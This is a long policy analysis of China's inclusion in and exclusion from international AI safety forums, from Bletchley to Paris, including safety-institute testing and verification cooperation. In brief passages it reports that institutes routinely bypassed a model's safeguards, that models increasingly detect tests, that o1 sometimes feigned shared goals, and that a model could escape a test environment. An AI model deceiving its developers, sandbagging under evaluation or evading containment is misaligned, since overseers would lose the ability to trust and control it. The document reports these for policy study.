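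Kishida joined the British summit by video link and promoted the G7's work. He announced that the G7 process would produce a comprehensive policy framework and a work plan by the end of the year, The Japan Times (2023) reported. Takuo Komori, who represented Japan at the ministerial meetings, discussed the next steps on the sidelines with ministers and officials from Britain, the United States, Italy and Australia. His ministry does not list a meeting with Wu.

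Japan therefore had an interest in which forum governments treated as the main one. Its G7 presidency ended in December, and a large new summit that included China could draw attention away from a code that Japan had only just brought to agreement. If China later wanted changes to the emerging rules, it could ask for them at the summit but not at the G7. These interests would explain some Japanese coolness towards a broad summit, but this is an inference, and direct evidence that Tokyo resisted is lacking.

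Britain took care to credit Japan's Hiroshima process. Sunak said in his closing speech that the agreement on testing new models built on it. The chair's summary, which the UK government published, recorded an expectation that the G7 principles and code would "establish a baseline" for leading developers. It attributed this expectation to "participants" in general, so it is unclear whether the Chinese shared it. Japan continued the process after Bletchley, setting up a Friends Group of countries that support it and a framework under which companies report on how they follow the code.

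The G7 could agree relatively quickly on rules for American, European and Japanese companies, but the Chinese government was not a member. Trager thought the summits could complement both the G7 and direct talks between Washington and Beijing, and told Time it was good "to have multiple irons in the fire".

### How Britain narrowed the invitation

The press reported that China might have a partial role before Cleverly confirmed its invitation on 19 September. According to Sumability's summary, POLITICO suggested in August that China might join policy discussions without playing a central part in the diplomatic events. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, later recounted a September report in the Guardian that Sunak was considering keeping Chinese officials out of half the summit because of concern about spying. China Daily, another state newspaper, attacked the plan on 18 September in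 *Sunak government politicizing AI if it hosts summit without Beijing's full participation* (2023).

Sunak's representatives were still discussing the terms with Beijing when Cleverly confirmed the invitation, according to Hughes (2023), in *China invited to Rishi Sunak's AI summit despite Westminster spy row*. Jeremy Hunt, the chancellor of the exchequer, said before the summit that China would not attend every part of it.

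The programme the UK government published on 16 October made it easy to divide the governments attending. On the first day everyone would meet for an opening plenary and eight roundtable discussions. On the second, Sunak would convene "a small group of governments, companies and experts" while Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, brought her foreign counterparts back together to agree next steps. The programme did not specify which governments would go to which meeting.

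On the eve of the second day, The National (2023) reported who would attend Sunak's first session, on international priorities for the next five years. China was not on the list, which included the UN and most of the governments that would back the testing plan, with Japan, South Korea and Singapore joining online. A second session, with the heads of the main AI companies, would deal with testing.

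Ten of the 28 countries that had signed the declaration took part in the testing agreement, along with the EU. China was absent, but so were 17 others, including India, Brazil and the Netherlands. Britain could therefore have presented the second day as a small meeting of leaders, without further explanation. Instead, Dowden told Bloomberg TV on the first day of the summit that "like-minded countries" would work together in some sessions and that "it might not be appropriate for China to join".

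On that first day, by contrast, China had a prominent place. The programme set aside time after Donelan's opening remarks for "nations at the frontier of AI development", and Wu was among the speakers. He called for countries to share AI knowledge and make the technology available "on open source terms", according to Horsfall's South China Morning Post opinion article, *For global AI regulation to succeed, China must have a seat*. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the consultancy Concordia AI, notes that he also cited Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative.

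Bill Drexel saw signs of tension with Washington in Wu's speech. Wu had defended the open release of models, which benefits China and which some in the West had begun to consider dangerous. He had also said that all nations have the right to develop and use AI, which Drexel took as a reference to the American chip controls. A sceptical ally could see these remarks as proof that China would use a seat at a safety summit to contest American policy. But the speech was public, and the Americans learned from it what China would want from any future negotiation.

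### Who met whom on 2 November

Nobody disputes that Wu attended on 1 November, but accounts of the following day differ. Most of the evidence is in Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023). Reuters obtained a statement from the Chinese science ministry, but the British government declined to comment. Wendy Hall and Trisha Ray of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, gave a different account in *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks*.

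| Account | Was China there on 2 November? | Which meeting? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| British description of Sunak's meeting | Not listed | A small group of "like-minded" senior representatives |
| Dowden on 1 November, quoted by Reuters | Might not join some sessions | Sessions for "like-minded countries" |
| British spokesperson, cited by Reuters | No comment on individual countries | No comment |
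| Chinese science ministry, cited by Reuters | Yes, Wu attended | A ministerial meeting |
| Hall and Ray | Yes, Wu attended | Closed meetings of "government leaders" |
| Horsfall | Yes, on both days | Not invited to a public meeting on safety and security risks |

Wu did not appear in the official handshakes or the group photograph. A journalist asked Sunak at his closing press conference why China had been left out of the final day. He did not answer directly but said he had got the outcome he wanted, with China engaged in the process. The Chinese ministry told Reuters to ask the British about the arrangements.

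The accounts are easier to reconcile because several meetings took place that day. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summarises three roundtables. Dowden chaired one on priorities up to 2028, Donelan chaired one on next steps for cooperation, and Donelan and Cleverly chaired a third together. None of the summaries lists who attended. Participants in the roundtable on cooperation discussed the planned scientific report on AI and urged countries to nominate experts to its advisory panel, which China did.

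Wu most likely attended one of Donelan's meetings rather than Sunak's session with the leaders. The Chinese ministry described the meeting as ministerial, and the programme had scheduled Donelan to reconvene her counterparts. Wu's rank also fits a ministerial meeting. Allen and Adamson of CSIS later wrote that the Seoul organisers had followed the Bletchley invitation list, "including inviting China to only the ministerial meeting". Only Hall and Ray's phrase and the Reuters headline suggest that Wu joined the leaders, and neither article identifies a leader who met Wu in a closed session.

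The UK government's *"State of the Science" Report* (2023), a statement dated 2 November, includes China among the countries represented at the summit, but does not establish that China was in any particular room. The official lists also differ slightly. The statement includes Mexico, which is missing from the declaration, and the Japanese ministry names New Zealand, which appears on neither British list of those represented.

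It is reasonably certain that Britain did not list China for the leaders' session, that China was not party to the testing agreement, and that the Chinese government publicly said Wu had attended a ministerial meeting that day. Britain did not confirm or deny this.

Reuters offered several possible reasons for the British silence. Ministers may have wanted to present a united front, China did not back the testing agreement, and Wu was junior to the others at Sunak's meeting. Rank may explain why he was missing from the photograph, but Dowden had already given a political reason for leaving China out of some sessions. The government also refused to discuss individual countries, which was odd because it had just named those that took part in the testing session. The silence did help ministers in one way, since critics at home could believe that China had left after the first day while Beijing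 could say that its delegate had attended both days.

### What the split protected and what it cost

The compromise made most sense as a way to protect technical information. The first day's roundtables dealt with biological and cyber misuse, sudden jumps in capability and loss of control, which officials could discuss in general terms. Testing is more sensitive because sharing details could expose a model's weaknesses, and might help a careless company pass a test without making its model safer. According to the UK government record of the leaders' session, the participating governments planned to have models built in their countries independently tested, develop shared methods and exchange staff. They would share results where they could do so "safely, securely and appropriately".

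Very little of this information existed in November 2023, however. Britain had only just launched its AI Safety Institute, whose first task was to build a testing process in time for the following year's models. If Wu had sat through the whole session, he would have heard plans and few, if any, results. The split mainly protected future cooperation, because the allies could start to design an exchange of sensitive findings without first agreeing on what China might see.

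The drawback was that the testing agreement covered no Chinese models. The Japanese ministry lists Alibaba and Tencent among the companies at Bletchley, but the ten companies that joined the leaders' agreement were all American or European. The summit's most practical measure therefore left out the developers whose importance had been the ministers' reason for inviting China. Joint testing with China was hardly realistic in 2023, so waiting for it would have delayed testing of the most advanced models of the time. The agreement included a promise to expand cooperation to "further countries", and the chair's summary gave the members' "existing close partnership" as the reason for the smaller group.

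It is hard to tell from published summaries whether the second day was more candid, because they would leave out the frankest remarks. Military AI offers a partial check, since Darren Jones had predicted that China's presence would take it off the agenda. The chair's summary notes that it was not the main subject "on either day". Leaving China out of the leaders' session did not bring the topic back, and the published programme had never included it. The other worry, that Chinese officials would inhibit discussion on the first day, cannot be tested this way.

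The loss of goodwill seems to have been small. Qin An, a Chinese security specialist, complained to Global Times that "like-minded" countries were forming a "small circle" around the United States. But after weeks of reports that its invitation would be partial, China accepted it, signed the declaration, and attended the next summit.

Participants in GovAI's workshop had argued for inviting China early because a government is more likely to respect a framework it has helped to shape. China had some part in the Bletchley declaration, which required very little of anyone, but apparently none in the testing agreement, which went furthest towards practical action. If they were right, the limited invitation gave China the least reason to respect the testing agreement, the most important part of the summit.

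The arrangement also made the government's account to Parliament less clear. The UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), a written statement of 9 November from the technology department, reported that "an unprecedented range of attendees" had agreed a series of measures, listing the testing of frontier models first. It did not name the countries that had joined the testing agreement or mention that China had not. An MP who relied on it could easily have concluded that China had accepted state-backed testing.

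### Whether the signature vindicated Sunak

Western commentators mostly welcomed the Bletchley Declaration but disagreed about its significance. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2* called it "a statement of intent for global AI safety governance". Allen and Adamson later judged it the summit's most significant diplomatic result and wrote that it called on developers to submit their models for safety testing. The declaration refers to developers' responsibility for safety, "including through systems for safety testing", but does not ask them to submit models to anyone.

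Martin found both the declaration and the testing agreement thin on detail. He still defended the invitation, arguing that no global set of principles "would be worthy of the name without Beijing's signature" and that excluding China would not have slowed its AI development. Horsfall conceded that China might not keep to what it signed, as Truss argued, but thought Britain was right to invite it anyway. Both defended the attempt to build agreement without claiming that it had already changed what China did.

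Drexel was the most doubtful. He told Time that anyone who thought the summit had brought the United States and China together on AI would "miss the forest for the trees", since Washington had declared "something close to economic war" on China over advanced chips. He did think the chip controls might help if they convinced Chinese leaders that they could not keep pace, since those leaders might then push for strict international safety rules to slow the Americans down. On that view, pressure might do more than an invitation to bring China to serious talks, but China's motive would make Washington wary of the result.

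Hall and Ray offered a less flattering explanation for the breadth of the agreement, suggesting that governments may find it easier to unite around "nebulous long-term risks" than around disputes over disinformation, copyright or elections. A government can agree that AI might one day cause a catastrophe without changing anything it does now. If so, a Chinese signature on a statement about such risks is weak evidence that China would sign something that affected its own policies.

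China's signature only partly supported Sunak's claim that his critics "were wrong". It disproved the view that China would never sign a joint text on AI risk, but critics who opposed the invitation itself could accept that China would sign and still think the drawbacks outweighed the benefits. American and EU officials who preferred a summit without China could also point out that the allies had reached their most specific agreement in a session China did not attend.

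The declaration's signatories, including China, resolved to build a shared understanding of the risks, while the testing agreement, made without China, set out plans to evaluate models, share results and work towards common standards. China's absence does not explain the whole difference, because 17 other countries were also missing, small groups find it easier to agree, and the companies whose models the governments wanted to test were in the room. Still, this rough comparison weakens the claim that China's signature was the summit's main achievement. A better case for Sunak is that he got both texts, and that inviting China to join the declaration did not prevent the testing agreement.

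He also slightly overstated the unanimity when he said that every nation represented at the summit had signed. The Japanese ministry counts New Zealand among the participants, and New Zealand did not join the declaration until October 2024.

### The same format in Seoul

South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit in May 2024 and again invited China only to the ministers' meeting. President Yoon Suk Yeol and Sunak chaired the leaders' session online on the first day, and some AI companies described there what they had done about safety since Bletchley. The ministers met in person in Seoul on the second day, while South Korea's foreign ministry held a separate AI forum at the same venue.

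The Seoul summit separated leaders from ministers more clearly than Bletchley had. At Bletchley, Sunak's small group and Donelan's ministers met in parallel on the same site, so it could be unclear which meeting a delegate present on the second day had joined. In Seoul, the leaders and ministers met on different days. The leaders did not gather in one place, and there was no group photograph that would have made a Chinese official's absence obvious.

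The order of events also changed. China signed the Bletchley Declaration before the smaller group met. In Seoul, the smaller group's leaders first adopted their own declaration and a statement of intent on cooperation between safety institutes, and China joined the discussion at the ministers' meeting the next day.

China signed the Bletchley declaration in November but not the ministers' statement in Seoul in May. Neither result shows much about whether Sunak was right to invite China, whose decision may have depended on the wording or on its relations with the hosts. The limited invitation got Chinese officials into both meetings, but it could not ensure that they would agree to anything there.

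## The network of AI safety institutes formed without China

At Seoul, leaders met in a session without China and adopted a statement of intent that led six months later to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Chinese access to this technical network was more sensitive than attendance at a summit, because the network's members can compare methods and results for years.

### What the institutes do

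CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network*, written shortly before the network first met, describes safety institutes as mainly researching risks, testing models in cooperation with the companies that build them, and issuing guidance for industry and government. Most institutes cannot compel a company to do anything, and the EU's AI Office is the only network member that also enforces regulations. The institutes were small in 2024. They typically had budgets of around $10 million a year, and the more established ones had 20 to 30 staff. Britain spent far more, about £50 million.

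The tests are sensitive because they can expose a model's weaknesses. In November 2024 the American and British institutes shared early findings from their pre-release tests of an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the American company Anthropic. They assessed its biological and cyber capabilities, its performance on software tasks, and its safeguards against answering harmful requests. TIME reported that both institutes could routinely get round those safeguards.

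### Who joined, and why China did not

Raimondo launched the network at Seoul, and it first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) named its members as Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Germany and Italy had signed the Seoul statement but took part only through the EU. Kenya joined without having signed it.

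Political distrust explains China's absence better than its lack of an official national safety institute at the time. CSIS noted that Kenya and Australia, both founding members, had not yet said whether they would set one up. It also recommended opening the network to countries that could show enough expertise and capacity to contribute. China would have been a stronger candidate than some of the founders on that test alone.

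American politicians said little in public about why the network did not include China. Raimondo described the work as "close, thoughtful coordination with our allies and like-minded partners", according to AFP's *US to host global AI safety summit in San Francisco* (2024). But in ABC News' *Biden administration to host international AI safety meeting in San Francisco*, she said she was still working out who else might come "in terms of scientists", and that every country ought to be able to agree on preventing the use of AI in nuclear weapons and bioterrorism. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was blunter, saying in a recorded message to the San Francisco meeting that the Chinese Communist Party must not "write the rules of the road".

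Schumer was worried about influence rather than leaked secrets. The network cannot set binding standards, but CSIS expected it to shape safety practices that would mainly affect American companies, and urged the United States to lead it. CSIS also thought American officials could use it to influence how the EU regulated those companies. Officials who use the network this way have a reason to keep China out even if its delegates would learn nothing secret. The second Trump administration's policy is consistent with this. NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses the American institute, said the institute would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions.

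Before the San Francisco meeting, Adan, Guest and Araujo suggested in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* that China could become an associate member, able to join working groups but not to vote. They compared this to the limited invitation to Bletchley. The network could instead admit particular Chinese scientists or research centres as observers. They thought short projects would suit such participants best, because if the cooperation went badly it would end with the project.

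The network has not expanded since, and it still had the same ten members when it met in Seoul in 2026. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The American institute had been its first chair.

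By then China had a body that could be invited, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which began work in February 2025 and presents itself as China's counterpart to the Western institutes. *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a coalition of existing organisations, centred on Tsinghua University in Beijing. Several of these organisations test models, though the quality of their tests is sometimes unclear. The association itself does not appear to be set up for testing. Its launch removed the objection that China had no institute, but a sceptic could still ask what a body that mainly represents China abroad would add to a network increasingly devoted to the science of testing.

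### Where technical cooperation could leak secrets

The security objection to working with China is that safety research can produce knowledge that also helps a rival build stronger models or attack existing ones. Although governments have been much more cautious, a good deal of knowledge already passes between China and the United States through published work. Chinese researchers have been the most frequent foreign co-authors of American AI safety researchers since 2017, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025).

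Bucknall and colleagues set out to identify which kinds of safety work are least dangerous for rivals to share. They started with four ways in which cooperation could hurt a participant:

- It could advance the capabilities of frontier models everywhere.
- It could help a rival catch up.
- It could expose secrets about something other than AI, such as weaknesses in a country's digital infrastructure.
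- It could give a partner an opportunity for sabotage, for example by hiding a flaw in shared software.

They then considered how far each danger applied to research on verification, shared protocols, research infrastructure and model evaluation. They concluded that rivals could cooperate more easily on verification and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations, but did not advise governments to avoid the harder areas altogether.

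These are expert judgements supported by technical reasoning and historical examples. The paper reports no experiment or survey, and it deliberately leaves aside the specific benefits of each kind of cooperation. Its co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, Robert Trager and Scott Singer. Their caution about evaluations, the institutes' main work, is more significant because they had already led or supported international work on AI safety.

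### Tests for dangerous capabilities

An institute testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon needs difficult questions written by specialists. Its staff then try various prompts and tools until they are confident they have seen the model's best performance, a process called elicitation. Elicitation methods are among the things a rival could most easily copy. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which greatly improved performance on many tasks and is now built into the standing instructions of some reasoning models. The questions may also draw on sensitive knowledge about weapons or cyberattacks, and a reliable test lets anyone trying to build a dangerous model measure their progress.

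If China and the Western institutes worked on tests together, each side could better interpret the other's results and avoid repeating work. They could also test models more thoroughly in several languages. Most importantly, each would have more reason to believe that the other's companies had looked for severe dangers before releasing a model.

Keeping China out of the network does less to protect this information than it might seem. Adan and colleagues thought methods for testing national-security risks might be best shared only among institutes whose governments already exchanged intelligence. They also advised against giving the whole network the early access to models that companies had given the American and British institutes. If governments follow this advice, the most sensitive material will not reach all ten members anyway.

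Some of the network's advice on testing is now open to anyone. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the network's first guidance document, which covers choosing tests, elicitation and comparing results. In a companion article, Canada's institute argued that testers should be open about their aims and methods but withhold test questions on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards, as well as what they learn about defeating a model's safeguards.

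The Canadian position supports Bucknall and colleagues' warning that evaluations can reveal too much. But the network's general advice on elicitation was evidently safe enough to put online, which suggests that "evaluations" is too broad a category for deciding what to share. Bucknall and colleagues partly allowed for this, saying that basic research into the science of evaluation carried less risk. Washington and Beijing would face the same choice about detail if they exchanged testing practice, as proposed in 2026. Chinese testers can read the network's guidance, but their government is not represented among the institutes that agreed it.

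### Checking compliance

If governments ever agreed to limit the development of dangerous models, they would need ways to check that everyone was complying. They might want to confirm how much computing power a company had used to train a model, or whether it had used a particular set of data. Bucknall and colleagues considered research on such methods relatively safe because it mostly tests claims the other side has already made and need not uncover new capabilities.

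Inspections could still reveal sensitive information. An inspector counting the chips in a data centre might also notice what security systems protect it. Engineers designing a checking device for AI chips might need detailed knowledge of the hardware. A government that helped write the checking software could hide a flaw in it and later use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such software in the open and paying people to find flaws. They also point to the Open Skies Treaty, which lets member countries fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory. The aircraft may carry only certified sensors, with a resolution agreed to let inspectors do their job while revealing little else.

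Cooperation on verification could bring larger gains than cooperation in any other area, because verification could partly answer Truss's objection that China would not keep its word. Each side would also trust a method more if it had helped to develop it. During the Cold War, American and Soviet scientists worked together on ways to verify limits on nuclear tests, and the results helped their governments make progress on arms control.

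AI verification was still immature when Bucknall and colleagues wrote. Secure methods for checking the use of computing power were at an early stage, and mathematical proofs of a system's behaviour were inadequate for language models. These methods may take years to develop, which is a good reason to begin joint research early, but governments could not yet have relied on them to enforce a treaty.

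### Reporting incidents

Before governments can warn one another about AI incidents, they need to agree on what counts as an incident, how serious one must be to report, and who should receive the report. Adan and colleagues list definitions of incidents among the information that institutes can share at very low risk. Bucknall and colleagues reach much the same conclusion, since common definitions and procedures mostly record what all parties already know.

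A report of an actual incident could give away much more. If a government admits that a model has escaped from a test environment, its rival learns something about what the model can do, and perhaps about an unfixed security hole. But the report also gives early warning, which could matter a great deal if the same failure might occur in the rival's models or spread across borders. Public incident databases rely on news reports, so they miss cases that companies and governments keep to themselves. Washington and Beijing evidently thought the exchange worthwhile, since they agreed in September 2026 to alert each other to serious incidents.

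A country that is ahead can benefit from sharing safety knowledge with a rival. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. The devices were simple enough to explain without compromising sensitive weapons information, and both countries were safer if neither had an accidental detonation. Incident procedures for AI may also be safe to share, although the details of a particular failure often will not be.

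The main drawback of negotiating shared procedures is political. Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that governments and companies use international standards to promote their own interests. They cite Chinese actors who used the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, to push through standards that then gave them an advantage over foreign companies in China. Bucknall and colleagues regard such misuse as exceptional, but it gives Schumer's worry about who writes the rules some basis even where the risk of leaks is small. A government that shares his worry may reject cooperation that its security experts would accept.

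### The scientific report that includes China

The *International AI Safety Report*, commissioned after Bletchley, avoids most of these difficulties because it reviews existing research and does not require governments to hand over secrets to take part. It can still be useful to testers in every country. The 2026 edition, for instance, warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release.

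Chinese experts have taken part in every edition of the report. According to *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences represented China on the advisory panel for the interim version of May 2024. Zeng was also China's nominee for the first full report, which the UK government published in January 2025. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, both of Tsinghua University, were senior advisers to that edition, and the Chinese AI company Zhipu was one of its industry reviewers.

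China again had a nominee on the panel for the 2026 edition, and Yao and Zhang remained senior advisers. Kwan Yee Ng of the consultancy Concordia AI was in the writing group for both full reports. Zhipu did not return as a reviewer. Chinese experts have helped write and review the report and advise its chair, though the independent writing team has the final say over the text.

The United States has moved in the opposite direction. Saif Khan, a Commerce Department official, sat on the panel for the January 2025 report, but the United States is not listed among the countries that nominated members for the 2026 edition. Bengio said the US government had commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version. The Commerce Department did not respond to a request for comment, so it is unclear whether the administration objected to the content or was withdrawing from international agreements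 more generally.

The American decision had little practical effect on the report, which does not represent any government's views. But the decision weakens one argument for including China in shared scientific work: that the two leading AI powers should at least accept the same account of the evidence.

### British cooperation with China since 2024

Labour took office in July 2024 and promised an audit of relations with China. That October, when Foreign Secretary David Lammy began a visit to Beijing and Shanghai, Singer urged the government to make AI safety one of its few areas of cooperation with China. He argued that neither country wanted terrorists to use AI to make a biological weapon, or a powerful model to deceive its developers. As evidence that such dangers were no longer purely hypothetical, he cited tests in which OpenAI's o1 model had sometimes pretended to share its developers'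 goals.

Singer took three proposals from a statement by leading Western and Chinese scientists. Governments would set up emergency arrangements, including ways for their AI safety authorities to meet and a minimum set of precautions. They would also create a framework to prevent the development of models that showed certain levels of risk, and fund independent research on verification. He thought these measures were unlikely to strengthen China's offensive capabilities or reveal what Western governments could do.

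His judgement is more convincing for the emergency arrangements and the verification research than for the framework on risky models. Bucknall and colleagues later also found common procedures and methods of verification to be the most suitable areas, but Singer was a co-author, so this is not fully independent support. To apply the framework, someone would have to test models for dangerous capabilities and convince other governments of the results, which would bring back the problem of how much to disclose about the tests.

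Britain also has more to lose than a country without a strong institute. American companies voluntarily let its officials examine their models. Adan and colleagues warned that companies might be less willing to do so if they expected the results to be shared more widely. Even well-designed cooperation with China could therefore reduce Britain's access if American companies or the US government doubted that their information was safe. British officials would have to convince the Americans, as well as themselves, that an exchange was safe.

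Another objection concerns the Chinese counterpart, an association that had yet to bring about rigorous safety evaluations of Chinese frontier models. Singer, Elmgren and Guest found that it had experts with strong government connections, but that official support for it probably came mainly from China's wish to take part in global discussions.

The same study contains some of the better evidence for engagement. Drawing on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language documents, Singer and colleagues concluded that including prominent Chinese figures at Bletchley and in other international forums had helped make AI safety a legitimate policy concern in China. They also thought the association might already be influencing the leadership. This evidence is more direct than the speeches by Chinese leaders that Singer had relied on earlier, but it too is evidence of concern rather than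 restraint.

Singer had also presented Britain as a possible bridge between Washington and Beijing. That role has become less valuable since the two governments began their own AI dialogue, which *AISN #82* reported in September (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Britain can still contribute technical expertise, but neither government needs it to arrange a meeting.

Under Labour, Britain has largely kept the division that Sunak's government made at Bletchley. It works with allies on tests and with a wider group, including China, on the scientific evidence. Its AI Security Institute plays a leading part in both. The institute provides much of the secretariat for the *International AI Safety Report*, and Britain coordinates the network that China has not joined. Neither role gives Chinese institutions a share in British tests, although Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, praised international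 cooperation in a foreword to the 2026 report. The emergency arrangements that Singer proposed would go further than either role.

British academics have more freedom to work with Chinese counterparts. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge and Zeng Yi led the programme behind the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November. Its contributors came from research organisations, industry bodies and Chinese companies such as Alibaba Cloud and Ant Group. Such work lets British and Chinese specialists exchange ideas without committing either government to act on them.

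## The Paris summit of 2025 and the second Trump administration

France hosted the third AI summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, three weeks after Donald Trump returned to the White House. The French dropped the British practice of admitting China to only some sessions, and a Chinese vice premier addressed the summit. China signed the final statement, but the United States and Britain did not. Western debaters had been arguing about whether China would join an agreement and keep to it, and now they also had to consider that the American government had rejected this one.

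### From safety to "action"

Britain had called its meeting a safety summit, but France named its own the AI Action Summit. According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, "action" mostly meant getting people and companies to use AI. More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries took part, which CSIS thought made consensus much harder to reach but helped France attract investors.

Anne Bouverot, President Emmanuel Macron's special envoy for the summit, explained its purpose to a parliamentary committee on 5 February. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu Commission des affaires étrangères* (2025), she wanted to make AI more concrete through examples from health, industry, climate and education. She also had a "clear" economic objective of putting France and Europe on the world map of AI. The summit's five themes were the public interest, work, innovation and culture, trust,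 and global governance. Bouverot promised a foundation to support open databases and software, and a coalition concerned with AI's effects on work and the environment.

Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in France at the end of the first day, much of it for data centres. Bouverot had told AFP that the summit's tone would be "neither catastrophising, nor naive" (Fortune, 2025). *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025), by the American research group DFRLab, described the new emphasis on competition and growth as a significant change from policymaking focused on safety.

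The change also meant that the organizers needed a different reason to invite China. Sunak's government had invited Beijing because frontier AI posed dangers that crossed borders, whereas the Paris summit was about investment and public benefit.

### How France justified a full place for China

The French and Chinese presidents had been dealing with China's participation since Xi Jinping visited France in May 2024. Xinhua's *China, France to enhance global governance cooperation on artificial intelligence* (2024) reports that the two countries promised then to strengthen global governance of AI. The Chinese text of their joint declaration, in Kankan News' *中华人民共和国和法兰西共和国关于人工智能和全球治理的联合声明*, describes the opportunities and risks of AI as global by nature, welcomes the Bletchley Declaration, and states that China was willing to join the 2025 summit and the preparations for it. Britain, by contrast,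 was still discussing China's terms six weeks before the Bletchley summit.

Beijing sent Zhang Guoqing, a vice premier and member of the Communist Party's Politburo, as Xi's special representative. He far outranked the vice minister who had gone to Bletchley, and came at France's invitation, according to Geopolitechs' *China's Vice Premier ZHANG Guoqing will attend Paris AI Action Summit*. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that Macron planned to meet him and the American vice-president, JD Vance, on successive days.

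Macron gave only general reasons. In *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), he said that he and Narendra Modi, the Indian prime minister and co-chair, believed in their capacity "to work in an open world, whatever the geopolitics will be". This meant working with the United States, China, India and "the whole world". He was addressing investors and companies as well as governments, and noted that many of the Chinese were in the room.

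The organisers' other theme was inclusion. The *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* called for AI "steered through inclusive governance" that would also preserve "our sovereignty". Julien Nocetti, a foreign ministry adviser who spoke to the committee in a personal capacity, said France wanted to bring together people from very different backgrounds to avoid the failings of internet governance, which critics had often called participatory but not pluralist. None of the deputies at the hearing asked why China was coming, and Bouverot offered no specific reason.

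She did tell them that France wanted a "third way" between the Americans and the Chinese, based on smaller, open-source models for particular uses. A host with that ambition has reason to want both powers present, since leaving one out would make the host look like the other's partner. This motive is an inference, but it fits Macron's remarks better than concern about catastrophic risk does.

Unlike the British case, the French one did not depend on the doubtful premise that attendance would make China more careful. Worries about leaks also had less force at a 1,000-person gathering about investment. But the objection about legitimacy was harder to answer, because the summit also dealt with the values AI should reflect, and even Singer had advised against working with China on those. Signatories of the Paris statement called for AI to be "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure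 and trustworthy" (DW, 2025). Signing the same statement hides the fact that those words mean something quite different in Beijing.

### What Vance told the summit

In *Remarks*, delivered on the second day, Vance (2025) said he would speak about "AI opportunity" rather than safety, the theme of the 2023 summit. He said American technology would remain the world's standard and other countries' first choice, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. He also said AI had to stay free of ideological bias and authoritarian censorship, and that it should help American workers, whom he did not expect it to replace.

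Vance spent much of the speech complaining about Europe. He criticised the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online content, and its data protection rules, which he said burdened small firms with endless compliance costs. He said the United States "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. He also suspected established companies of asking for safety rules to protect their position. He still said the world needed "international regulatory regimes" that encouraged AI rather than strangled it. The administration went further in 2026 and rejected global governance of AI outright.

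This part of the speech indirectly weakened the case for inviting China. Supporters had hoped that rivals would eventually accept limits together. But a government that wants very few limits on its own companies has little to offer Beijing in return for Chinese restraint, even if China attends the summits.

Vance later warned about authoritarian governments. He did not name China, but few listeners can have doubted whom he meant. He said "hostile foreign adversaries" had used AI to rewrite history, spy on users and censor speech, and that some regimes had stolen the technology to strengthen their military intelligence. He told the "international friends" in the audience that partnering with such regimes "never pays off in the long-term". Buying subsidised surveillance cameras and 5G equipment, he said, meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master" that would dig into its information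 infrastructure.

These warnings are about buying technology and, like Truss's appeal to the Huawei decision, have little bearing on who should attend a summit. Vance himself attended a summit where a Chinese vice premier was also a guest, and he did not complain about the vice premier's invitation. But his word "partnering" could also cover joint research or a shared regulatory body, and an ally anxious to please Washington might have read it that way.

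Vance said the administration would instead protect American AI and chips from theft and misuse, and work with allies to "close pathways to adversaries attaining AI capabilities that threaten all of our people". This approach relies on export controls for much of what Sunak had hoped to achieve partly through diplomacy. Trager had noticed in 2023 that American officials also hoped export controls would do this, but by the Paris summit the US government no longer combined that hope with support for international work on safety. RTÉ reported that Trump was not sending the American AI Safety Institute to the summit.

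### Why Washington and London did not sign

The two governments turned down the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), which committed its signatories to very little. It covered only civil uses of AI and says that earlier summits had done the same. CSIS describes a very short text about wider access to AI, its effects on jobs and the environment, and international cooperation. The signatories agreed to create a platform for public-interest AI and a network of observatories to study employment.

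The US government did not explain its refusal, according to the Law Gazette, a British legal magazine. CSIS says the Americans reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. These reports are plausible because Vance's speech attacked the "social agendas" that governments and companies had promoted through AI.

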